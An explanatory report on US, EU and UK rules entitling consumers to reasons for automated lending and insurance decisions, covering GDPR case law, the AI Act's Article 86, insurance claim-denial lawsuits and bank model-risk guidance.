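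Insurers also buy many of their models, and state insurance departments do not directly regulate the vendors. The NAIC has proposed that vendors register if insurers use their data or models in operations that directly affect consumers. In March 2026, regulators were considering industry comments that could narrow this requirement, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the registry would not be a licensing system, and insurers would still have to check their vendors.

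### New York and Colorado

New York expects insurers to tell customers more. In July 2024, its Department of Financial Services issued Circular Letter No. 7, which covers the use of AI and external consumer data in underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) and pricing. If an insurer refuses someone, limits their cover or charges them more, the department expects it to give details of all the information behind the decision, including the specific source. The insurer should also tell them whether it uses AI or external data about them, and that they can ask which data led to the result.

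An insurer cannot give a vague reason on the grounds that a vendor's algorithm is secret. The CFPB took much the same position on complex credit models in a circular it has since withdrawn. An insurer that buys a risk score needs a contract that entitles it to the reasons for the score. Circular letters state the department's interpretation of existing law, so an insurer could still dispute it in court.

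In its letter, the New York regulator also expects insurers to show that their data and models are actuarially valid and to analyse them for unfair discrimination, according to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024). If a model disproportionately affects a protected group, the insurer should check whether there is a legitimate reason for this and then look for a less discriminatory alternative.

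Colorado's 2021 insurance law bars insurers from using external consumer data, or algorithms and models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other listed characteristics. Insurers must tell the state's insurance commissioner what external data they use and how, and assess the risk of discrimination. The law is separate from Colorado's 2024 statute on AI in consequential decisions.

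The commissioner puts the law into effect through regulations for each type of insurance. The governance regulation first covered life insurers in 2023 and was extended to private car and health insurers in October 2025. Insurers must have a process for handling consumers' questions and complaints that gives consumers clear enough information to take meaningful action after an adverse decision. This is a more useful aim than listing factors, because a life insurance applicant could act on learning that a data broker had wrongly recorded her as a smoker, but could do little with "lifestyle data". Under the regulation, insurers decide how much detail this requires.

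California may add its own rules. In November 2026, its insurance department asked insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

### Reasons for refusing a claim

The strongest American right to reasons in insurance comes from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which predates the right to reasons for credit refusals. ERISA covers benefits from private employers, including most health and disability plans that people get through work. A plan that denies a claim must give the "specific reasons" in writing, in language the claimant can understand, and allow a full and fair review of the denial.

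Labor Department regulations specify what a denial letter must contain. The letter must cite the plan provisions behind the denial, describe any further material needed to complete the claim, and explain why the plan needs it. If a health plan relied on an internal rule or guideline, it must provide the rule or offer a free copy. If it considered a treatment unnecessary or experimental, it must explain the clinical judgement as applied to the patient's circumstances, or offer that explanation free on request. Someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate must decide the appeal, without deferring to the first decision.

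On request, the claimant can also see all documents relevant to her claim. These include records the plan considered or generated while making the decision, even if it did not rely on them. A model's score for her claim seems to qualify. It is less clear whether she could also obtain a vendor's description of how the model works.

For other types of insurance, most states have adopted some version of the NAIC's model law on unfair claims practices. It requires a prompt, reasonable and accurate explanation when an insurer denies a claim or offers a compromise settlement. Neither this law nor ERISA mentions predictive models.

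A valid reason for denying a claim has to come from the policy and the facts. For example, the policy may exclude flood damage, or a patient may now be able to walk safely without daily therapy. If a model flags a claim and a doctor then examines the file and agrees, the insurer can truthfully give the doctor's reason in the denial letter. But if the doctor merely signs what the model recommends, the letter may give a good medical reason that played no part in the decision, and the claimant cannot tell from the letter which happened.

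In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, the plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors used a program called PxDx to deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In March 2025, a federal court in California allowed the suit to proceed. Cigna says PxDx is simple sorting technology that does not use AI. The program matches a procedure code against a list of diagnoses, so its results are easy to explain. But the plaintiffs allege that no doctor considered their cases, and a more interpretable program would not address that complaint.

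Duties to explain denials also do not fully cover what a model does earlier in the process. An insurer may use a model to pick out claims for extra checks, which can delay payment for weeks without any denial. State rules may require the insurer to explain why it needs more time, but "we need more documents" would not explain why the algorithm picked that claim. Fenwick reports that homeowners in *Kelly v. State Farm*, filed in Alabama in October 2025, allege that the insurer's claims algorithms disproportionately harmed Black and other non-white policyholders.

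### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known case about a predictive model in claims concerns Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits to older and disabled Americans. ERISA does not govern these plans. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool, nH Predict, that compared each patient with past patients to estimate how long she would need care after leaving hospital.

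In November 2023 the families of two deceased policyholders sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. One policyholder, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after 19 days of therapy, and that his family then paid for about a year. It also alleges that the company overrode doctors' judgements with predictions from nH Predict and pressed employees to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

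According to the complaint, patients or their families won more than 90 per cent of appeals, but only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealed. The 90 per cent figure may overstate the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If UnitedHealth refused 100,000 patients, about 200 would appeal and about 180 would win, but the other 99,800 refusals could have a much lower error rate. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. That fits the families' account, but other changes at the company could also have contributed.

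On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces the state laws behind them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth had said in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, so the court could compare that promise with what the company did without ruling on Medicare's standards. He also excused the families from completing Medicare's long appeals process before suing. The suit then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

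Medicare's notice rules help explain why few patients might object. When a plan decides to stop paying for a nursing-home stay, the first notice states when coverage ends and that the patient can appeal. The plan must give a detailed explanation, with the facts of her case, only after she starts a fast-track appeal, so she doesn't have it when deciding whether to appeal.

### Limits on automated denials

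Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. The Medicare agency explained in guidance that February that a plan may therefore use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but cannot end her care on the basis of that prediction alone. The agency later proposed further rules on AI in these plans, but left them out of its final rule of April 2025. Since January 2026, a separate rule has required Medicare Advantage plans and several other types of health insurer to give a specific reason when they refuse to authorise treatment in advance, though it does not cover drugs.

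California has gone further since January 2025 by barring AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified professional can make that decision. Texas and Arizona passed their own limits on automated medical denials in 2025. None of these state laws applies to health plans in which the employer pays workers' claims itself, because ERISA exempts those plans from state insurance regulation. Such plans cover most Americans insured through a private employer.

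These laws work only if a person actually reviews the decisions. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC working group in August 2026 that when he asks insurers about governance, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. He had seen little documentation of this. He suggested asking whether the reviewer has the information, time and authority to question a result, and looking for examples where a person had changed one. Such records would be better evidence in a case like Cigna's than any explanation of the software.

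### European and international guidance

European insurance supervisors expect insurers to explain both prices and claims decisions, but let them choose the methods. The *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, sets out for national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI. It mainly concerns uses such as car insurance pricing and claims handling, because the AI Act has its own requirements for pricing life and health cover.

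According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EIOPA Consults On Draft Opinion On AI Governance And Risk Management* (2025), EIOPA's consultation draft allowed an insurer to avoid "black box" algorithms, or to use complex systems only for limited tasks such as fine-tuning a traditional model. An insurer could also use explanation tools if it took account of their limitations. Where it could not fully explain an output, human oversight might compensate. The trade body Insurance Europe (2025) objected that supervisors might treat such expectations as binding. The final opinion introduces no new rules, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025).

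Under the final opinion, insurers also remain responsible for systems they buy. If a vendor's secrecy limits what an insurer can learn, the insurer can seek assurance through contracts, audits or tests. New York's approach is stricter on this point. An audit might show that a vendor's pricing model works well overall without explaining any one customer's premium.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), whose members come from more than 200 jurisdictions, offers similar options in its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025). The paper creates no new requirements, but it advises supervisors to require meaningful explanations, especially where a system may materially affect consumers or an insurer's solvency. It recommends tools such as Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, and warns that even the best tools have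 limitations, which insurers should document.

The paper's sample explanations are less careful. In one, the insurer tells a customer that her premium was influenced 40 per cent by her driving history, 30 per cent by her vehicle and 20 per cent by her location. She would not learn whether each factor raised or lowered her premium, or which customers she was being compared with, and the remaining 10 per cent is unexplained. In another, the insurer tells a claimant that it flagged her claim because its timing and nature "matched patterns requiring additional verification". A precise answer could teach dishonest claimants what to avoid, and the IAIS accepts that insurers may have to withhold details, but an honest claimant would have no idea what to correct. The phrase would almost certainly be too vague under ERISA as the reason for denying a claim.

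The IAIS acknowledges that a desirable level of explainability may be impossible for very complex systems, such as those that combine images, audio and text. For these, it advises insurers to consider other safeguards, including human oversight. Where the risks are high or the explanation tools fall short, insurers "could instead consider alternative simpler models". This is a suggestion, so an insurer might reasonably keep a complex claims model and have a person check its results. If that person refuses a claim, her letter will still need to give a reason based on the policy and the facts.

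## What can a person in the European Union or Britain demand after an automated decision?

Neither the EU nor Britain has a general rule that lenders and insurers must give reasons to customers they turn down. American lenders owe reasons to almost every consumer they reject, whether a model or an employee made the decision. In the EU and Britain, a customer's rights depend mainly on whether software made the decision alone and, if not, on how heavily a person relied on it. The customer usually also has to ask for an explanation to get one.

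### The two articles of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, governs controllers, the firms and public bodies that decide why and how to use personal data. Under Article 15, anyone can ask a controller for a copy of the data it holds on them. If the controller makes an automated decision covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for them. The controller normally has a month to answer and cannot charge a fee.

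Article 22 of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. It is less clear when Article 22 covers automated pricing. The EU's data protection authorities suggested in 2018 guidelines that a price could qualify if it was so high that it effectively prevented a person from buying. A €40 rise in a driver's premium probably would not qualify.

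The EU's Court of Justice reads the article's "right not to be subject" to such decisions as a ban that applies even if the customer doesn't object. A firm may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. When the firm relies on the contract or on consent, she can have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the result. The rules are tighter for health data. A life insurer that decides automatically from an applicant's medical answers generally needs her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

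A right to an explanation of a particular decision appears only in the preamble, not in the binding articles, so lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed. Two cases about credit scores have largely settled the question.

### When a score is itself the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a Court of Justice of the European Union case better known as *SCHUFA*, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but it cited trade secrecy in refusing to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

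If SCHUFA was right that only the lender had made a decision, nobody could have given her an explanation. The bureau would have had no decision to explain, and the lender would generally not know how the bureau had arrived at the score. The Court closed this gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient.

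The ruling depends heavily on that finding. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produces its scores automatically or that refusing credit is the type of decision Article 22 covers. The open question was whether a score is a decision at all, and the Court relied on the German court's description of what lenders do to answer it. The same score could therefore be a decision if it goes to a bank that rejects 97 per cent of applicants below a cut-off, but only information if the bank rejects 60 per cent of them. The Court set no percentage, and applicants cannot easily find out what a bank does with other people's scores.

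A bureau whose scores count as decisions needs one of the three exceptions. It usually has no contract with the people it scores and may not have their explicit consent, so it may have to rely on authorisation by law. The German court doubted that Germany's law on scoring was sufficient, because it covered how scores are used but not how they are produced. The Court of Justice left that question to the German court.

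A bank can avoid Article 22 by having an employee properly weigh the score along with the other relevant information. The 2018 guidelines require that employee to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, so routine sign-off does not count. The applicant gets a more careful decision but loses her GDPR right to an explanation of it. Two newer laws, described below, partly fill that gap.

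### What the explanation has to contain

In the second case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment from the Court of Justice of the European Union. When the customer asked how the firm had assessed her, it said it had used certain socio-demographic data and weighted them equally, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch. An Austrian court held in 2019 that this answer did not let her understand how the firm had reached its prediction.

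The firm's answer may have been true, but it was useless to someone who didn't know which data the firm meant. It also didn't help explain the oddest feature of the case, which was that the customer had a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a European consumer law blog.

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a right to an explanation. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand.

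Sending her the algorithm fails this test, and so does describing every step of the calculation in detail. The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let a person express her view of the decision and contest it. Few customers could find what they want to dispute in a page of formulas, even a complete one. A controller whose model is hard to explain owes the same explanation as one with a simple scorecard.

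The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could meet the test. Suppose a bureau gives scores from 0 to 100, the phone company accepts customers with 60 or more, and a customer has 52. The bureau could tell her that it used her age, her address and a record of two unpaid bills, and that without the bills she would have scored 64. If the bills belong to somebody else with the same name, she knows what to challenge. If the bureau tells her instead that she would have passed had she been ten years older, she has nothing to correct, but she has good reason to ask whether the firm may lawfully use age in that way.

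This kind of statement is a counterfactual explanation, and computing one for a complex model raises its own problems. The consumer law blog describes it as part of what the controller must provide, but the judgment states only that a national court could consider such information sufficiently transparent and intelligible. A bureau may therefore choose another form of explanation, provided the person can still see how the bureau used her data.

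American lenders may list "length of residence" as a reason without saying how it counted against the applicant. The European test seems stricter here, since the controller has to explain how it used the data. But American lenders must give the principal reasons, and the Court did not require this of controllers, so a clear description of six inputs and their roles might comply and still leave the customer unsure which of them led to her rejection.

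### Who decides what is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access where disclosure would endanger a business secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A controller that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests case by case and decides how much the customer may see.

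This takes the decision about disclosure away from the firm, which has the most to gain from secrecy. The customer may still not learn the weights in a scoring formula, since an authority might reasonably conclude that she can contest the automated decision without them. A firm that claims secrecy can also force her into a formal procedure over a small contract.

These procedures are slow. The woman in *SCHUFA* complained to the data protection authority in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the Court's ruling, which the German court then had to apply. The customer in *Dun & Bradstreet* won a final judgment in Austria in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the case reached the Court. Later applicants can cite both rulings in a letter, so they should have less to argue about.

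### The right to a human review of a credit assessment

Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 applies whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer reads the resulting score and makes the decision. The borrower can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

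A lender that rejects an applicant must inform her without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell her about her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. If it rejected her because of information in a credit database, it must name the database and the categories of data it considered. This notice is closer to an American adverse action notice than anything in the GDPR, though the lender still gives its explanation only if she asks.

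The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including small loans and many "buy now, pay later" plans that the previous directive left out. It does not cover mortgages. Under a separate mortgage directive, a lender that rejects an application must say so and, where applicable, disclose that it based the decision on automated processing, but it does not have to explain the assessment.

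A directive takes effect through national law. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass their laws and were due to apply them from 20 November 2026. France did so by an ordinance of September 2025, but several countries, including Germany, missed the first deadline. The delay matters because a consumer cannot enforce a directive directly against a private bank. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but cannot create a right to a review that no statute contains. A borrower therefore needs to check her own country's law before citing Article 18.

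### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system, and a deployer, which uses it. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on providers and are meant to make the systems safe and well documented. Article 86 is unusual because it gives a right to the person affected.

The deployer of an AI system owes the explanation to the person affected. If a bank uses a scoring model bought from a software company to turn down an applicant, she asks the bank. Under *Article 86* of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the bank must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the system played in its procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms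 her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Like the Consumer Credit Directive, Article 86 covers decisions in which a person took part, because the decision only has to be based on the system's output. It also concerns the decision, not just the prediction, so the woman whose bank refused her a loan at 7 per cent interest but would have lent at 12 per cent could argue that the interest rate was one of the decision's main elements.

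Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, accepts that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. If the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it as well, Article 86 would mainly help people who apply for mortgages, or for life or health insurance, when an employee makes the final decision with the help of a model. The words "to the extent" could let it apply in other cases too, for example if a bank explained its credit assessment but not the system's role in the refusal.

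BEUC argues that the explanation should also let a consumer tell whether the firm broke the AI Act, for example by using biased data or failing to supervise the system, so that she can complain to the authorities under Article 85. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment gives this argument some support, because the Court decided what an explanation must contain by asking what the person needed it for. But the argument fits the wording of Article 86 poorly, since a bank can describe the main elements of a refusal fully and truthfully without mentioning how the model was tested. BEUC also asks for guidelines that would have firms explain decisions without being asked and, when they refuse to explain, give reasons within a fixed time. Article 86 itself contains no deadline.

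### Which systems are high-risk

Article 86 covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the act, except those used in critical infrastructure. Two entries in the annex concern finance. One covers systems intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. The other covers systems for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance. The annex does not list car insurance, home insurance or loans to companies. A system must also meet the act's definition of AI, which requires it to infer how to generate its outputs. A scorecard with points set by hand probably does not meet that definition.

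On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which give examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. According to the law firm William Fry, credit scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages are high-risk, whether the lender or a third party supplies them. Systems used solely for a specific function such as pricing a loan are not, though the firm warns that this depends on a careful look at what the system does. The distinction is awkward because lenders commonly use the same estimate of risk to set the price and to decide whether to lend, so a customer who gets a loan at a high rate may find that only the scoring model was classed as high-risk.

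In life and health insurance, the category mainly covers pricing. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), the draft lists systems that process applicants' health data to help insurers decide whether to accept them and on what terms. It leaves out systems that check whether a health insurance claim is valid. A European patient whose insurer used such a system to help refuse her claim would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, although she could turn to the GDPR if nobody had really reviewed the refusal.

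A system stays on the list even if a person approves its results. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026), a commentary from the law firm DAC Beachcroft, explains that under the draft only the system's intended purpose matters. Providers can claim an exemption for systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, such as translating an application, but not for those that profile people, as many creditworthiness models do.

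The guidelines are not binding even when final, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the act. Kowalski expected the final version by the end of 2026, while Slaughter and May (2026) noted that the Commission had no formal timetable for adopting it. The Commission does not appear to have adopted the final version by early December.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

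Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. It is not obvious whether the regulation also postponed the right to an explanation.

On its face, the amendment did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86. The amended Article 113, which sets the dates, postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and the amendment does not mention it, so the general date of 2 August 2026 should apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers the amendment, confirms that the general date has not changed except for provisions with their own dates. The legislators' reasons also support this reading. They wanted more time because technical standards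 and national authorities were not ready, but a bank can tell a customer why it refused her without a technical standard. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) also gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the right in a consumer manual, but that was before the amendment.

A bank could argue that the Article 86 right to an explanation exists but does not yet cover any system. The right applies to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The customer might reply that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

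The bank has a better argument in Article 111(2), also amended in 2026. For high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the postponed rules start, "this Regulation" applies to operators, including deployers, only if the systems' design later changes significantly. The article refers to the whole regulation and makes no exception for Article 86. Every credit model in use today went into service before December 2027, so on a literal reading no bank yet owes anyone an explanation under Article 86. McCann FitzGerald similarly writes that such systems are not subject to the act unless their design changes significantly or public authorities use them.

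The wording of Article 111(2) is against the customer. Her best reply, and a fair one, concerns the article's purpose. The legislators' preamble describes it as a grace period that spares firms additional requirements and certification for existing products, and nothing in the preamble suggests that they meant to suspend the rights of the people affected. Most likely, Article 86 has formally applied since August, but a bank can resist almost any request made under it before December 2027. The bank may be able to resist for longer, since an unchanged model stays exempt after that date. Lenders regularly retrain their models on new data, and courts may have to decide whether that changes a model's design.

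Even if the first reading is right, a customer may not know that she has anything to ask about. The act requires firms to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them, but that duty has been postponed. For now, a rejected applicant can more safely rely on the GDPR or her national credit law.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed amending the GDPR, through another regulation in the same "Digital Omnibus" package. The draft would replace Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of the circumstances in which a firm may make them. These are the same three as now: a contract, a law or explicit consent. At present a customer can argue that automation was not "necessary" for her contract because an employee could have made the decision. Under the draft, a firm could rely on the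 contract even if an employee could have made the decision.

The draft would give banks and insurers some certainty. Customers would keep the right to human intervention and to contest the decision, and the Dun & Bradstreet test should still apply, since it rests mainly on Article 15. However, firms could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting her data. A rejected borrower who wants the information for a discrimination claim might have to justify her motives before she gets an explanation.

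None of this is law. In August 2026 Kowalski reported that the European Parliament was still considering the draft and that its members had proposed amendments. The German security firm usd expects agreement on the remaining parts of the package in the first half of 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*).

### The British rules

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A British bank no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent before it lets software refuse a loan. It can usually rely on its legitimate interests instead. The old restrictions still apply to sensitive data such as health records, so they still affect life insurers.

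In exchange, the firm must give the customer information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. These safeguards largely match the rights in the EU, except that the duty to provide information about the decision is now explicit. The act does not specify that this information must include reasons. The customer can still seek reasons under Article 15, which Britain retained and which gives her a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, although the firm now only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search for her data.

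The British rules apply where there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and a firm judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The rules should therefore cover decisions where an employee approves whatever the model recommends. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the definition could change without a new act of Parliament.

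British courts may take account of *SCHUFA* and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment but don't have to follow them, because the Court of Justice decided both after Brexit took full effect. A British credit reference agency could therefore argue, as SCHUFA did, that it only supplies a number. If a court agreed, a customer might have to ask the lender for an explanation that only the agency could give.

Britain also has no equivalent of Article 86 or of the directive's right to a review. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a lender that rejects an applicant because of information from a credit reference agency must generally say so and name the agency. She can then get her file and correct it. But if an employee genuinely considered her application, neither that act nor the data protection rules entitle her to know which information in the file counted against her.

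## How well must a bank or insurer understand its own model?

A bank may have to convince its supervisor that it understands the model that scored an applicant, even if it doesn't have to tell the applicant why she was rejected. This requirement usually falls under model risk management, a firm's process for documenting, testing, approving and monitoring the models it uses. Model risk is the danger that a firm loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone uses it for a purpose it doesn't suit.

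Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed national guidelines on the subject from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Most of these guidelines never mention explainability, but firms would struggle to meet many of the requirements without it.

### From inventory to monitoring

Suppose the bank in the car loan example replaces its scorecard with 500 boosted trees. It first enters the new model in its inventory, a register of every model in use or under development, and rates the model's risk.

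The developers then document the model's theory, assumptions, data and limitations. For a scorecard, the table of points provides much of this documentation. A printout of 500 decision trees would be just as complete, but nobody could learn from it how the model treats income, so the developers also need to include something like a chart of how the predicted risk changes as income rises.

Next, the bank's independent validators try to find fault with the model. American guidance calls this "effective challenge" and says the challengers need expertise, independence and enough standing to get the model changed. They check whether the model's design and assumptions make sense (its "conceptual soundness") and compare its predictions with what happened.

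Comparing predictions with outcomes can miss serious faults. Suppose a model gives 10,000 past borrowers an average default risk of 4 per cent, and 410 of them defaulted. The model passes, because chance alone often produces a gap of that size from the expected 400 (the standard deviation is about 20 if defaults are independent). But suppose the model also treats a blank income box as a sign of low risk, because staff used to leave the box blank for existing customers whose salaries they could already see. It will predict well as long as only those customers have blank boxes. Once the bank lends through a website where new customers can skip the question, the model will underestimate the risk of those who do, and the bank may not find out until they default a year or two later. A validator with a chart of how the income variable affects predicted risk could spot the problem before the website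 launches.

A manager or committee then approves the model, perhaps on the condition that staff use it only for existing customers. To set a sensible condition, the approver has to know where the model is likely to fail. Many of the guidelines also expect directors and senior managers to understand the firm's models well enough to challenge them.

After the launch, the bank monitors whether the model still works. Lenders often track changes in their applicants with the population stability index,

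PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*),

where *e* is the share of applicants in a group when the bank built the model, *a* is the share now, and the sum runs over all groups. If blank income boxes go from 5 per cent of applications to 20 per cent, the index is about 0.23, just short of the 0.25 that lenders commonly treat as a major shift. This tells the bank that its applicants have changed. It does not tell the bank whether the change matters, which depends on how the model uses the income box.

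Under the 2011 American guidance, staff who used a model were also supposed to be able to question its assumptions when its results made no sense. A loan officer who sees only a score can't do that. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues raise a further problem with models that update themselves on new data. Some guidelines require firms to follow a set process when they change a model, but it is unclear which updates count as changes. An overnight update could, for example, reverse the effect of income on the trees' predictions without anyone having decided to change it.

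### Why opaque models get more questions

Firms apply all these steps more strictly to riskier models. To rate a model's risk, they consider how much depends on it, how it could affect customers and how complex it is. A hard-to-explain model used for something important will therefore probably get a high rating, and the firm will then face stricter demands to explain it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the guidelines make explainability matter most for the models that lack it.

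Validators can read a short scorecard in an afternoon, so they have little reason to spend months on it. A complex model means extra work for the bank, which should use one only if the better predictions justify that work.

A greater weakness is that the firm usually does the rating itself. It can reduce its workload by rating a model as not very important, and it may do so honestly if it considers only its balance sheet. A model for a small loan product puts little of the bank's money at risk, but a refusal is just as serious for each applicant. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the existing guidelines do not explicitly cover the firm's responsibility to customers affected by a model's results, and they think this should change.

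### The American guidance of 2011 and its replacement

For fifteen years the main American text was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. SR 11-7 asked for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, though it did not use the word "explainability". It also asked for a review of each model at least once a year.

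On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the earlier guidance. The new text, attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and known as SR 26-2, keeps the basic steps but sets lower expectations for several of them. Banks decide how often to validate a model. Documentation should be "adequate", but the text no longer mentions readers unfamiliar with the model. It also drops explicit expectations about the board's role, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

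SR 26-2 comes closest to requiring an explanation in its passage on conceptual soundness. It says that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while for others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. This is realistic for boosted trees, which have no economic theory to evaluate. But because the passage says "or", a bank could compare its trees with an older scorecard, find that they predict defaults better, and consider the design validated without explaining anything. Such a comparison would not have caught the blank income boxes.

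The guidance still treats complexity as a source of risk, so the irony that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues noticed in the older texts remains. The guidance also limits the term "model" to complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, that rule is therefore not a model, but Regulation B still requires the lender to give the bankruptcy as its reason.

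The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Most American banks are far below that size, but smaller banks may need the guidance if they rely heavily on complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of the country's banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state agencies' umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

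SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, even for large banks, and states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. A footnote adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says slightly more cautiously that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. An examiner who finds that nobody at a bank understands its main lending model therefore has to argue that this is unsafe, rather than simply point to a missing document.

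The 2011 guidance was not law either, but banks had come to treat it as a standard that examiners would enforce. It is too early to tell whether they will now spend less on understanding their models. They can still lose money on models they don't understand, and they must still give applicants accurate reasons.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds older documents that dealt with these matters more directly: the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and a booklet in its examiners' handbook. The 2021 version of the booklet contained the OCC's own definition of explainability, based on what bank personnel can understand, and instructed examiners to check whether banks' risk ratings took explainability into account.

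### What the American guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It covers other AI, including boosted trees and neural networks that predict defaults. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has described SR 26-2 as applying only to traditional models and basic AI applications, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

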